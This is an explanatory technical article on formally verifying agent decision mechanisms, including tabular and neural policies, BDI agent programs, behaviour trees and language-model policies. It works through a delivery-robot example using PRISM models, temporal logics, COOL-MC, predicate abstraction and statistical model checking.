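# Verifying agent decisions across policies, agent programs and other decision mechanisms

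## Agents, decision mechanisms and formal verification

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) describes an agent, at its most general, as a computational entity that makes its own decisions. An agent's environment is everything outside it that can affect it or that its actions can affect. A warehouse robot is an agent, and so is a language model that books flights through a web browser. Each contains a decision mechanism, which is whatever turns the agent's inputs and internal state into its next action.

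An agent's decision mechanism can be a policy, an agent program, a behaviour tree or a language model. A policy maps the current state to an action or to a probability distribution over actions. Engineers can store it in a table when there are few states or compute it with a neural network when there are many. An agent program is written in a language whose constructs are beliefs, goals, plans and intentions. Such languages include Gwendolen, GOAL and AgentSpeak, which Anand Rao introduced in 1996. A behaviour tree, which roboticists adopted from the computer games industry, arranges checks and actions in a fixed order of priority. More recently, engineers have used language models that take a description of the situation as input and output the next action.

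Formal verification uses mathematical proof or exhaustive algorithmic search to establish that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Researchers developed it separately for several of these decision mechanisms, with different tools and often different notions of a requirement. The decisions to be verified are high-level. In the systems that Dennis and colleagues study, a feedback controller continuously steers and stabilises the system, while a separate component chooses what to do, much as a human pilot or operator otherwise would.

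### A delivery robot

For example, suppose a delivery robot starts at its base with a full battery of three units. The delivery site is two successful moves away, with one stop halfway. Each attempt to move uses one unit and succeeds with probability 0.9; otherwise the robot stays where it is. Instead of moving, the robot can charge, but only at the base, which takes one step and restores the battery to three units. Once it leaves the base, it cannot turn back. The robot fails if its battery is empty anywhere but the site, so it may arrive with an empty battery. The probability that it reaches the site without failing must be at least 0.98.

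Two policies for this robot are the test cases. Under the always-go rule, the robot always attempts the next move. Under the recharge rule, it charges whenever it is at base with less than a full battery, and otherwise moves. The rules differ only when the robot is at base with one or two units of charge, and the decision that separates them is "recharge if low". Real robots face a similar decision. *Formalizing the Execution Context of Behavior Trees for Runtime Verification* (2021) describes a robot that must interrupt its navigation task whenever its battery falls below 30 percent, drive to a charging station, wait until the battery is full and then resume the task.

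### One decision in four notations

In a table, "recharge if low" takes up one entry for each state it applies to. The entry for the robot at base with two units is

(base, 2) → charge

and a complete table for this robot has only five entries, since there are only five situations in which the delivery is still under way.

A neural network receives the same situation as numbers, say (0, 2) for base and two units, and returns a score for each action. The robot takes the action with the higher score, so if moving scores 0.3 and charging scores 1.9, it charges. No single part of the network has to correspond to the word "low". The rule appears only in the pattern of outputs, so recovering it requires trying the inputs or analysing the network's arithmetic. Practical networks have to handle far more combinations. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trains a network that takes the condition of three bridges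 as input and selects one of four maintenance measures for each, which gives 64 possible joint actions.

An agent program expresses the decision as a plan. In AgentSpeak it could look like this:

```
+!deliver : at(base) & not battery(3) <- charge; !deliver.
```

The part before the colon is the trigger, here the arrival of the goal `deliver`. The guard, also called the context in the AgentSpeak literature, is the part between the colon and the arrow, and it sets a condition on the agent's current beliefs. The body follows the arrow and lists the steps to carry out. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) gives the same general form of goal, guards and actions. This plan's body has the agent charge and then post the goal again, so that the program selects a plan again using the new battery reading. The guard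 tests a stored belief about the battery, which may not match its actual charge.

As a branch of a behaviour tree, the decision has this shape:

```
Selector
    Sequence
        At base?
        Battery below full?
        Charge
    Move
```

A signal called a tick starts at the root and travels down the tree. Each node it reaches returns success, failure or running, where running means an action is still under way. A sequence ticks its children in order and stops at the first one that fails or is still running. A selector, called a fallback in *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (Colledanchise and Ögren, 2017), also ticks its children in order but stops at the first one that succeeds or is still running. With the robot at base and two units left, both checks succeed, the charging action runs, and the tick never reaches Move. Halfway to the site, the check "At base?" fails, so the sequence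 fails and the selector ticks Move.

Once a designer fills in the remaining cases, all four versions choose the same action in every situation this robot can meet, but they differ a good deal in what an outsider can inspect.

### Beliefs, goals, plans and intentions

Most agent languages are based on the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model. A belief is a stored item the program treats as true, such as `battery(2)`. A goal is a condition the agent is to bring about. A plan is a recipe for doing so, usually written in advance by the programmer, and an intention is a plan the agent has adopted and may have partly carried out. These items and the events still awaiting a response make up the agent's mental state. An interpreter runs the program in a loop called the reasoning cycle, which begins with new perceptions and messages. *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (Vieira,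 Moreira and colleagues, 2011) describes the rest of the cycle for AgentSpeak. The interpreter picks one pending event and collects the relevant plans, which are those whose trigger matches the event. From these it keeps the applicable plans, whose guards follow from the current beliefs, and adopts one as an intention. It then executes one step of one intention. The programmer supplies the functions that choose among events, applicable plans and intentions, so two agents with identical plans can still behave differently.

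An agent commits to its intentions, meaning that it persists with an adopted plan rather than choosing again at every step. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) describes the store of intentions as the partially executed plans to which the agent has already committed. Suppose the body of the charging plan were `charge; move; move` instead. After charging, the robot would attempt two moves, and if the first failed, it would attempt the second from base with two units left, when the recharge rule requires charging. Sources disagree about how firm this commitment is. Léveillé holds that a BDI agent must complete a selected plan, and considers this a major limitation because the plan may become irrelevant before it is finished. In *Toward Campus Mail Delivery Using BDI* (2020), a robot with a very similar job reassesses its intentions as the cycle repeats and drops those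 that no longer apply. How firm the commitment is probably depends on the language and on how the programmer uses it, which is a reason to check the program that will run rather than a general idea of BDI.

### Environment models

A proof about an agent's effect on the world needs a mathematical description of that world. When chance plays a part, this description is usually a Markov decision process (MDP). Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, define an MDP as a tuple (*S*, *s*₀, *Act*, **P**, *AP*, *L*). *S* is a finite set of states, *s*₀ is the initial state and *Act* is a finite set of actions. For each state and each action available in it, **P** gives a probability distribution over next states. *AP* is a set of basic propositions, and the labelling *L* assigns to each state the propositions that hold there.

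For the delivery robot, a state is a position together with a battery level. Moving from (base, 3) leads to (halfway, 2) with probability 0.9 and to (base, 2) with probability 0.1. Two labels suffice for the requirement: "site" for the states in which the robot has arrived, and "failed" for those in which the battery is empty anywhere else. In PRISM, a widely used modelling language, the core of the model takes five lines, with `pos` running from 0 (base) to 2 (site) and `bat` from 0 to 3:

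```
[move]   pos<2 & bat>0 -> 0.9:(pos'=pos+1)&(bat'=bat-1) + 0.1:(bat'=bat-1);
[charge] pos=0 & bat>0 -> 1.0:(bat'=3);
[end]    pos=2 | bat=0 -> 1.0:true;
label "site"   = pos=2;
label "failed" = pos<2 & bat=0;
```

Each command consists of an action name, a condition under which the action is available, and the possible updates with their probabilities. A prime marks a variable's new value. The `end` command leaves the state unchanged once the delivery has succeeded or failed.

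This model does not specify whether the robot moves or charges at base. A decision mechanism makes that choice, and running it inside the environment model produces the induced model. If only chance remains, with no choices left, the induced model is a Markov chain. The construction also works for neural networks, and *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects trained policies to the model checker Storm for this purpose.

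A decision mechanism may not receive the exact state as input. Gross therefore defines a policy over observations, with a separate function that maps each state to the observation the policy receives. In the bridge study, the observation is the same as the state because the inspectors' condition ratings are assumed to be correct. The delivery robot's position and battery readings are also initially assumed to be exact.

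### Temporal logic and model checking

Model checking algorithms decide whether a transition system, such as an induced model, satisfies a property written in a temporal logic. Temporal logics extend propositional logic with operators for time, and the three most relevant here differ in what they quantify over.

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is about single runs. The formula

¬failed U site

uses the operator U, "until", and reads: the robot does not fail at any point before it reaches the site, and it does reach the site. A system satisfies an LTL formula if every one of its runs does. As a demand on the delivery robot this is hopeless. The robot arrives halfway with at most two units, and two unsuccessful attempts in a row will then empty the battery whatever the mechanism does.

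Computation tree logic (CTL) is about branching futures, and can express that something remains possible. The formula

AG (failed ∨ EF site)

reads: in every state that the system can get into, either the robot has failed or there is some continuation on which it reaches the site. (AG stands for "on all paths, always" and EF for "on some path, eventually".) It holds in the robot's environment model as long as both actions are open, since even at base with one unit the robot can still charge.

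An example in *BehaVerify* (Serbinowska, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), a tool for checking behaviour trees, shows that the choice of operator can change whether a property holds. A drone on a grid may move north, south, east or west at every tick, with nothing steering it towards its goal. The claim that it always eventually reaches the goal is false, and the model checker returns a counterexample, a concrete run that violates the property. For example, the drone could move back and forth between north and south forever. But the claim that it is always *capable* of eventually reaching the goal is true, because some sequence of moves leads there from any square. If the drone instead chose its directions at random with fixed, equal probabilities, it would reach each goal with probability 1 on a finite grid, but CTL cannot express that.

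Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) supplies the means. The robot's requirement becomes

P≥0.98 [ ¬failed U site ]

which reads: with probability at least 0.98, the robot reaches the site without having failed before. The part in brackets is the LTL formula from above. The operator in front of it replaces the demand on every run with a threshold on the probability of the runs that comply. Model checkers such as Storm can also compute the probability itself. Where the model still contains open choices, they can compute its highest or lowest value over all policies.

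### How verification differs from testing

A tester runs the system a number of times and checks the results. For the delivery robot, a tester might run 100 trial deliveries and accept at most two failures. A mechanism with a true success probability of 0.97 does not meet the requirement, but it would pass this test about 42 percent of the time. More trials reduce the margin of error but never eliminate it. A model checker, by contrast, accounts for every run of the model, including very rare ones.

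That guarantee depends on how accurate the model is, so one response has been to check the program itself. Dennis and colleagues point to Java Pathfinder, which explores all execution paths of a Java program, though typically far more slowly than a checker that works on a model. Its extension AJPF does the same for programs in Gwendolen. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) emphasises that AJPF checks the code that the agent will run in operation. A typical property is that the agent will eventually *believe* it has reached the goal location. Because this property concerns only the agent's beliefs, a robot with a faulty position sensor could satisfy it far from the goal. Dennis and colleagues accept this limit deliberately. They verify what the agent chooses given its beliefs, and leave the effects of those choices to a separate analysis.

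An exhaustive search also covers only the properties that someone has written down. Serbinowska and colleagues rebuilt a drone controller from another group's earlier work, as closely as differences between behaviour-tree libraries allowed, and added a requirement that the drone land when its battery becomes critical. The rebuilt controller violated this requirement because some nodes in the tree resume a running action without repeating earlier checks, so the response to a low battery could mask the later, critical warning. The original specification had not required a check of the battery, and the fault had gone unreported.

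A verification result therefore applies to one mechanism, in one environment model, for one property. In practice, mechanisms change more often than the jobs they do. The operator of the delivery robot might begin with a table, replace it with a trained network when the number of routes grows, and later switch to an agent program or a language model. The operator then needs to know what a proof that one mechanism meets the requirement shows about another mechanism meant to do the same job.

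## Verifying a policy

A policy is the simplest decision mechanism to verify, because its choice depends only on the current state. Volk and colleagues call such a policy memoryless and treat it as a special case of a function of the whole path so far. Mechanisms with memory need some preparation before the same methods apply.

Step-wise verification looks at single decisions and checks whether any input in a given set makes the policy pick a forbidden action. Multi-step verification looks at whole runs and works out what can happen, and with what probability, when the policy acts repeatedly in its environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) uses these terms and describes the step-wise tools as more mature.

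### A single decision

If the policy is a table, answering the single-step question only requires reading the relevant entries. A neural network accepts far too many inputs for that, so the analysis has to cover ranges of inputs at once. Marzari and colleagues define the problem by a network *f*, a set *X* of inputs and a set *Y* of unsafe outputs. The policy violates the requirement if some *x* in *X* produces an output *f*(*x*) in *Y*. Checking this requires no model of the environment. *X* is often a small region around one reading, to allow for sensor noise.

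Suppose a very small network controls the delivery robot while it is at base. Its only input is the battery level *b*, and it has one hidden unit:

h = max(0, b − 1)

A unit that replaces negative values with zero is called a ReLU. The network then computes a score of 1 + h for charging and 1.6h for moving. Charging scores higher with one or two units of charge. With three, moving scores 3.2 and charging scores 3, so at base this network follows the recharge rule. But the network's input can be any number, so we can also ask whether it chooses to move for some value of *b* between 1 and 2.

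A constraint solver searches for a counterexample by combining the network's arithmetic, the input range and the unsafe outcome into one set of conditions and looking for a value of *b* that meets them all. The ReLU creates two cases. If h = 0, moving would require 0 ≥ 1, which is impossible. If h = b − 1, moving would require 0.6(b − 1) ≥ 1, so *b* would have to be at least about 2.67, which is outside the range. Neither case has a solution, which proves that the network always charges when *b* is between 1 and 2. If the range had extended to 2.9, the solver would have returned a counterexample such as b = 2.8.

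Bound propagation works with ranges throughout. When *b* lies between 1 and 2, h lies between 0 and 1, so the score for charging lies between 1 and 2 and the score for moving between 0 and 1.6. These ranges overlap, so the check is inconclusive. The overlap arises because the check ignores that both scores rise together. The usual remedy is to split the input range and try again. For *b* between 1 and 1.5, charging scores at least 1 and moving at most 0.8, so charging always scores higher in that half. Between 1.5 and 2, the ranges still overlap slightly (at least 1.5 for charging, at most 1.6 for moving), but splitting again at 1.75 removes the overlap.

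Both methods can require a great deal of computation. Each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so a network with 50 ReLUs may have more than a quadrillion. The problem is NP-hard, and repeated splitting takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Marzari and colleagues compared tools on networks trained for control tasks and found that bound propagation consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. They recommend solvers for debugging, where a concrete counterexample is useful.

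A more ambitious goal is to find every input on which the policy fails. In the survey's comparison on an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to map the whole unsafe region, while an approximate method called PREMAP covered 90.8 percent of it in 12.8 seconds.

### Whole runs

A single-step check requires someone to decide in advance which actions are unsafe in which states. For the delivery robot, the unsafe actions are not obvious. The always-go rule never attempts anything impossible, and setting off with two units of charge often works. Whether it works often enough depends on everything that may happen afterwards.

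Gross describes how COOL-MC builds the induced model one state at a time. COOL-MC starts in the initial state and queries the policy for an action. It looks up which states can follow that action in the MDP, and with what probabilities, and adds only those states to the model. It then does the same for each new state, skipping any that it has already visited or that cannot affect the property. When no states are left to expand, the result is a Markov chain, which COOL-MC passes to Storm.

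For the recharge rule, the procedure starts at (base, 3), where the policy's action is to move. This adds two states to the chain: (halfway, 2), reached with probability 0.9, and (base, 2), reached with probability 0.1. At (base, 2) the action is to charge, which leads back to a state already in the chain. From (halfway, 2) the robot either arrives or drops to (halfway, 1), and from there it either arrives or fails. The state (base, 1) never appears, so the policy's entry for it doesn't affect the result.

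Storm's calculation is easy to do by hand here. From halfway the two rules behave identically. With one unit left the robot arrives with probability 0.9, and with two units it arrives with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Under the always-go rule, a robot at base with two units needs two successes in a row, which has probability 0.81. From a full battery, the always-go rule therefore succeeds with probability

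0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.972

which is below the required 0.98. Under the recharge rule, a robot whose first attempt fails goes back to a full battery and is in the same position as before. If *x* is the probability of success from a full battery, then

x = 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1x

so 0.9x = 0.891 and x = 0.99. The recharge rule meets the requirement.

No other policy can do better than 0.99, because the robot never gets halfway with more than two units. Comparing a policy with this maximum, which Storm can also compute, is often informative. In Gross's bridge study, the trained network let at least one bridge fail with probability 3.55 percent over 20 years, while the best possible policy had a failure probability of zero. (Gross warns that the study's deterioration rates are partly invented, so the absolute figures mean little.)

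Building only what the policy can reach also saves memory. The full bridge MDP has 156,579 states and about 51 million transitions. The chain for the failure property has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, and building and checking it took 51 seconds. How much the method saves depends on the policy and the environment. Gross, Jansen and colleagues report that it reduced the number of states from 8,576 to 252 for a taxi policy. In a task where an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a 10 × 10 grid, the number of states fell only from 1.08 million to 1 million, but transitions fell from 119 million to 29 million. A laptop with 8 GB of memory could handle this smaller model, although Storm had been unable to handle the full MDP on it. On a 12 × 12 grid, the construction took almost two hours and the check then failed.

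For small environments, Storm or PRISM can check the full MDP directly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for a model of intensive care. COOL-MC is still useful there because the model identifies its states only by number. The tool translates each number into the patient data it stands for and adds labels using the user's rules, so that a property can refer to clinical conditions.

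### The policy and its wrapper

COOL-MC uses the policy only to choose actions. The environment model, the construction of the chain and Storm's calculation are the same whether the policy is a table, a network or something else. The procedure is also the same whether a language model wrote a network's weights or the network learned them by trial and error.

Other methods depend on the form of the policy. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) translates the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The method groups states into regions and computes upper and lower bounds on the probability of each action in each region. This lets it handle continuous environments, where no procedure could visit every state. Gross, Jansen and colleagues point out, however, that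 the translation works only for certain network architectures.

If a policy returns a probability for each action, the chain must include the successors of every action the policy might take, weighted by those probabilities. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) extends the COOL-MC approach to such policies. Earlier work assumed that the policy always takes its most probable action, which can give the wrong verdict. Suppose the delivery robot charges with probability 0.4 and moves with probability 0.6 whenever it is at base with one or two units. Under that assumption, the policy becomes the always-go rule, which fails because it succeeds with probability only 0.972. The actual policy succeeds with probability 0.981 and passes.

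A policy may also choose an action that is not available. In the bridge study, this happens when the network picks a set of repairs that costs more than the remaining budget. The simulator then substitutes the first available action in a fixed order, which under the study's numbering is to do nothing to any of the three bridges. The verification result therefore applies to the policy together with this substitution rule.

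The wrapper can determine whether a policy succeeds. Suppose a network follows the recharge rule at base but also selects the charge action at the halfway stop, where there is no charger. The wrapper substitutes the only available action, which is to move, and Storm computes a success probability of 0.99. If the real robot's software instead ignores commands it cannot carry out, the robot would stop halfway and never arrive, so its probability of success would be zero. A single-step check for unavailable actions would have found the mistake. The robot therefore needs to run the same wrapper that was verified.

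### Language models as memoryless policies

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, used the same loop to check language models. To make a language model act as a policy, they added a function at each end. An encoder *I* turns the state into a prompt that describes the task and the current situation, the language model *f* produces a text, and a parser *O* extracts an action from it:

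π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

If the parser finds no valid action, it returns a default action or raises an error. The encoder and parser are part of what Storm checks, so rewording the prompt creates a different policy.

The study covers five open models with between 1.5 and about 7 billion parameters, in three small environments. In Taxi, a car must avoid running out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid of ice to reach a frisbee without falling into one of four holes, and two times out of three it slides sideways from its intended direction. In Stock Market, a trader must avoid losing all its money and shares. The table gives the probability of failure for each model and for a network trained on the same task.

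| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: in the water | Stock Market: bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained network | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The language models mostly did worse than the trained networks, although the researchers did not try to optimise the prompts. The language models were also small, so their scores are not a reliable indication of how larger ones would perform.

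Two of the good results are less impressive than they look. Mistral never falls into the water on Frozen Lake, but its Markov chain contains only four states, and the shortest route to the frisbee passes through seven. The chain matches a policy that chooses "up" in every cell of the top row, so the agent slides back and forth along the edge forever. The property being checked covered only falling in. The delivery robot's requirement would rule out such a policy because it also requires the robot to arrive. DeepSeek-R1's perfect score in Taxi comes from a chain of six states. While that chain was being built, the parser twice found no valid action in the model's answer, so the default action may account for part of the score.

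The method also works only if the model gives the same answer every time the loop presents the same state, so the researchers fixed the random seeds. The result therefore holds for the model with that seed, and a deployment that samples its answers freely would be a different policy. Checking such a policy exactly would require the probabilities of the possible answers, which Ollama, the software that ran the models, did not provide.

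Speed also limits verification, because each reachable state requires a call to the model. Llama 3.2 took 678 seconds for 691 states in Stock Market, about one second per state. At that rate, the 27,856 states of the bridge study would take more than seven hours. DeepSeek-R1, which generates a chain of reasoning before it answers, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

### Grouping states

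COOL-MC visits states one by one, so it cannot handle environments with too many states or infinitely many. Predicate abstraction groups states instead. A predicate is a condition that is true or false in each state, such as "the battery is full", and an abstract state consists of all the states that agree on every predicate. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) adapts the technique to neural policies. Its method, policy predicate abstraction, includes a transition between two abstract states only if the policy takes a step from at least one state in the first group to one in the second. The abstraction contains every run the policy can produce and possibly some it cannot, so if no unsafe state is reachable in the abstraction, the policy is safe.

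The predicates "at base", "battery full" and "at most one unit" are enough to prove that, under the recharge rule, the delivery robot never stands at base with one unit of charge or less. A failed first attempt to move takes the robot from the group "at base, full" to the group "at base, not full, more than one unit". If the policy could choose to move from there, another failure might bring the robot down to one unit. A solver finds that the policy never chooses to move in that group, so the abstraction has no such transition and the claim holds. An abstraction of the environment alone would have included the transition, and the verifier would have reported a possible violation.

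This saves no work for a battery of three units, because the middle group contains only one state. With 3,000 units, the group would contain 2,998 states, and the proof would still need just one solver query. That query checks whether the network picks a certain action anywhere in a set of inputs, so it covers only a single step. Policy predicate abstraction combines the results of many such queries into a result about whole runs.

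*A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) lists several restrictions. The method requires access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task, most of its optimisations work only for ReLU networks, and the user has to supply the predicates. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) removes the last restriction by choosing the predicates automatically. Its algorithm starts with a rough abstraction and looks for an unsafe path. If the path is real, the policy is unsafe. If the path is an artefact of the abstraction, the algorithm adds predicates that rule it out and tries again. With a neural policy, a path can also be false because the network would have chosen a different action in the states actually reached, even if every step is physically possible.

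The method again uses the policy only in its queries to the solver, so a different solver should allow a different kind of policy. Jain, Cascioli and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*. In a tree ensemble, each decision tree adds a number to an action's score, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Jain and colleagues call the method "agnostic to the policy representation", if a suitable solver exists. The general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi are also suitable, but they were competitive only on the smallest problems.

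Jain and colleagues replaced Marabou, the solver used for neural networks, with Veritas, which is specialised for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only limits on individual variables, such as 2 ≤ x < 5, but the abstraction also needs conditions that link variables, such as y − x = 3. The researchers therefore built these conditions into the policy. For each combination of values that breaks a condition, they added a tree that lowers the relevant action's score enough that the policy cannot choose it. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but most conditions in this setting involve only a few.

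They used the same device to make the policy choose the best available action. The wrapper in the bridge study instead replaces an unavailable choice with a fixed substitute, so the same scores can produce different policies under the two wrappers.

The tree ensembles, which learned by imitating neural networks, performed about as well as the networks in these benchmarks and were typically orders of magnitude faster to verify. One benchmark, in which a simple robot must not drive into a wall, had real-valued variables and so infinitely many states.

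All of this work checks whether an unsafe state is reachable at all. That test is too strict for the delivery robot, which can fail under any policy. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to decide whether the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a given bound. Its algorithm derived useful bounds in experiments where translating the problem for existing probabilistic model checkers was ineffective.

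### Sampling runs

Statistical model checking simulates runs and uses the results to estimate the probability of a violation, with a stated margin of error ε and a stated chance δ that the conclusion is wrong. It doesn't require a list of states or access to the policy's internals, so it works for any mechanism that can run in a simulator.

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification*, use a version that stops at the first violation. If enough random runs pass without one, we can conclude with confidence of at least 1 − δ that the probability of a violation is at most ε. For the delivery robot, with ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.05, this takes 149 successful deliveries in a row. The recharge rule would pass this test only about 22 percent of the time, even though it meets the requirement. Estimating the success probability to within 0.008,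 the gap between the always-go rule and the requirement, takes up to about 29,000 runs by a standard bound. Showing with 95 percent confidence that failures occur less than once in a million runs takes about three million runs without a failure.

Curcio and colleagues built this check into training. When a simulated run violated a constraint, they added that run's conditions to the training set and trained the controller again. For a quadrotor drone, the region of starting conditions that passed was 224 times as large as the region a control-theoretic method could certify mathematically. However, the mathematical certificate rules out violations entirely if its modelling assumptions hold, while the statistical one allows a small probability of violation. The statistical certificate also covers only runs of a fixed length, under conditions drawn from the distribution the engineers chose.

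Statistical model checking gives stronger guarantees than falsification, which also relies on simulation but only searches for a run that breaks the specification. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes falsification as effective for finding bugs but as giving weaker guarantees than verification.

It is currently hard to say which method scales best for whole runs. Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for multi-step verification, and only three of the tools in their main comparison address it. They also consider transformers, which most language models use, an open problem for methods that analyse a network's internals, because parts of a transformer's arithmetic do not break down into linear pieces as ReLU networks do. COOL-MC avoids this difficulty by using only the network's outputs, but it has to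 run the network in every state it reaches.

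## One definition for policies, agent programs and other mechanisms

To build an induced model, COOL-MC only needs a policy to provide an action for each world state it reaches. An agent program may not have a single action for each world state, because its next action can depend on a plan it adopted several steps earlier. The same construction still works if each state of the model also includes the mechanism's memory.

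### Internal states, update and choice

For this purpose, a decision mechanism has four parts:

- a set *M* of internal states
- an initial internal state *m*₀
- an update rule *u*, which takes an internal state and a new observation and returns the next internal state
- a choice rule *c*, which takes an internal state and the current observation and returns an action, a probability distribution over actions or a set of permitted actions

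At each step the mechanism receives an observation *o*, moves from its internal state *m* to u(m, o) and applies the choice rule to the new state. If the choice rule returns a distribution or a set, the next observation has to include the action the agent took, since the internal state could not otherwise record it.

A memoryless policy has one internal state, so its choice depends only on the observation. An agent program's internal state is its mental state, and its reasoning cycle applies both rules when it revises beliefs, adopts plans and executes a step.

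A language model that sees only the current state in each prompt, like those that Gross and colleagues verified, is memoryless too. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes the model as a stateless inference engine and an agent as a loop around it that accumulates state. In the simplest case, that state is the context, meaning the text of instructions, observations and earlier outputs that the model receives at each call. The update rule appends new text, and the choice rule runs the model and extracts an action from its answer.

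A policy that depends on the whole path so far also fits the definition, with the path as its internal state. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the Markov chain of such a policy one state for every possible history. Most mechanisms store far less, and a separate set *M* makes it possible to keep only what they store.

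### The product with the environment

The induced model of a mechanism with memory is a product whose states are pairs of a world state *s* and an internal state *m*. COOL-MC's loop can build it with a few changes. The loop starts from the pair (*s*₀, u(*m*₀, *o*₀)), where *s*₀ is the initial world state and *o*₀ is what the mechanism observes there. At each pair (*s*, *m*), it follows every action the choice rule allows. For each possible next world state *s*′, with observation *o*′, it computes the next internal state *m*′ = u(*m*, *o*′) and adds the pair (*s*′, *m*′) to the model if it is new.

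If *c*(*a* | *m*, *o*) is the probability that the mechanism chooses action *a*, the product moves from (*s*, *m*) to (*s*′, *m*′) with probability

Σₐ c(a | m, o) · P(s, a, s′)

With noisy sensors, each possible observation leads to its own successor, weighted by the probability of that observation. Every pair has the same labels as its world state, so the formula for the delivery robot's requirement stays the same and keeps its meaning. The product is a Markov chain if the choice rule always returns a single action or a distribution, and an MDP if it sometimes returns a set with more than one action.

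Defining the product for an agent program also requires choosing how to treat reasoning cycles that change only the mental state, for example by adopting a plan. Each such cycle can be a separate step that leaves the world unchanged, or a single step can run the interpreter until the next external action. Counting every cycle as a step produces more states, but it also makes it possible to detect a program that deliberates forever without acting.

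Another convention puts the memory into the environment. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023), the state of the MDP includes any information available to the agent for deciding what to do, so a memoryless policy is enough. The resulting Markov chain is the same, but the environment model has to change whenever the mechanism does. Keeping the memory separate from the environment lets one model of the robot's battery and route work for every mechanism.

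### Commitment as memory

Suppose the delivery robot runs this program:

```
+!deliver : at(base) & battery(3)     <- !go.
+!deliver : at(base) & not battery(3) <- charge; !deliver.
+!go      : not at(site)              <- move; !go.
+!go      : at(site)                  <- true.
```

With a full battery, the program adopts the intention to move until the robot is at the site. It has no plan for dropping that intention, so it keeps trying to move even if an attempt fails. Apart from its beliefs about position and battery, the program needs only two internal states, `none` and `go`. The update rule switches from `none` to `go` when the robot is at base with three units. The choice rule returns "move" in `go` and "charge" in `none`.

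In the world state (base, 2), where the robot is at base with two units of battery, its action depends on its internal state. If its first move from a full battery has just failed, the internal state is `go` and the robot moves again. If it was idle when a customer requested a new delivery, the internal state is `none` and the robot charges first.

Starting from a full battery, the product contains the same steps as the always-go rule and gives the same success probability, 0.972. Starting from a new request with the battery at two units, the robot charges first and then also succeeds with probability 0.972.

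| Mechanism | Starting with a full battery | New request at base with two units |
|---|---|---|
| Always-go rule | 0.972 | 0.81 |
| Recharge rule | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Committed program | 0.972 | 0.972 |

No policy over world states alone can produce the last row, even if it chooses at random. Such a policy treats a robot whose first move has failed exactly like one that starts with two units. If *x*₃ and *x*₂ are its success probabilities from base with three and two units, then

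x₃ = 0.891 + 0.1x₂

for any policy that ever leaves base with a full battery. With *x*₂ = 0.972, *x*₃ would have to be 0.9882. A policy over pairs of world state and intention reproduces the program easily, with one entry for (base, 2) and `go` and another for (base, 2) and `none`.

If the program dropped its intention after every step and chose again, it would follow the recharge rule and succeed with probability 0.99. Many designs lie between these extremes. Simari and Parsons (2006), in *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, describe an agent that keeps a plan until it realises that the plan will no longer work, or that its intention is out of reach or no longer the best one. Suppose the robot reconsiders only when the plan can no longer work. With two units at base, the plan can still work. With one unit it cannot, so the robot drops the plan and charges. Its success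 probability *x* from a full battery satisfies

x = 0.891 + 0.1 × (0.81 + 0.1x)

which gives about 0.982, enough to meet the requirement. This program differs from the fully committed one only after two failed moves at base, which happens in one delivery out of a hundred.

The programmer does not always control how firmly a program commits to its current plan. *Reasoning about agent execution strategies* (Alechina, Dastani and colleagues, 2008) compares two ways of running the same program in SimpleAPL, a small agent language. Under the non-interleaved strategy, the interpreter finishes one plan before it chooses another. Under the interleaved strategy, it may adopt a new plan between any two steps of the current one. Their logic uses a true-or-false variable to mark each plan that has started, and the non-interleaved strategy blocks new plans while any of these variables is true. The variables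 are part of the internal state, although they do not appear in the program text. Alechina and colleagues argue that most interesting properties depend on the strategy, and that verifiers should therefore check a program under a particular strategy.

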